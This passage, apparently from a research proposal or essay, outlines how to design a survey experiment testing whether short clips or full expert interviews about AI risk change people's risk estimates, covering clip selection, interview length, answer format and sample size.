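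The choice of clips could decide the result in advance, because a researcher who picks the most frightening minute will probably find that clips frighten people. A better design would combine clips that circulated with randomly chosen minutes in which experts give an estimate. The speakers should include both sceptics and people who are worried, since leaving out a sceptic's admission that there is some risk could make the sceptic seem less concerned than they are.

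The full recording is the hardest part to run because few people will sit through a 99-minute interview, and those who do may be unusually interested in AI. Researchers could use interviews of about twenty minutes, pay people enough to finish and try to get a guess even from those who stop early. They could also ask half of each group for percentages and half for odds, because the answer format can change people's estimates.

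The study needn't be very large. If guesses within each group typically vary by about 25 percentage points around the average, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference requires 400 people per group, using the standard rule of thumb 16 × (25/5)². Four groups would need 1,600 people for one interview, about half as many as took part in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. Testing a single speaker would show only how people interpret that speaker, and covering several would require more participants.
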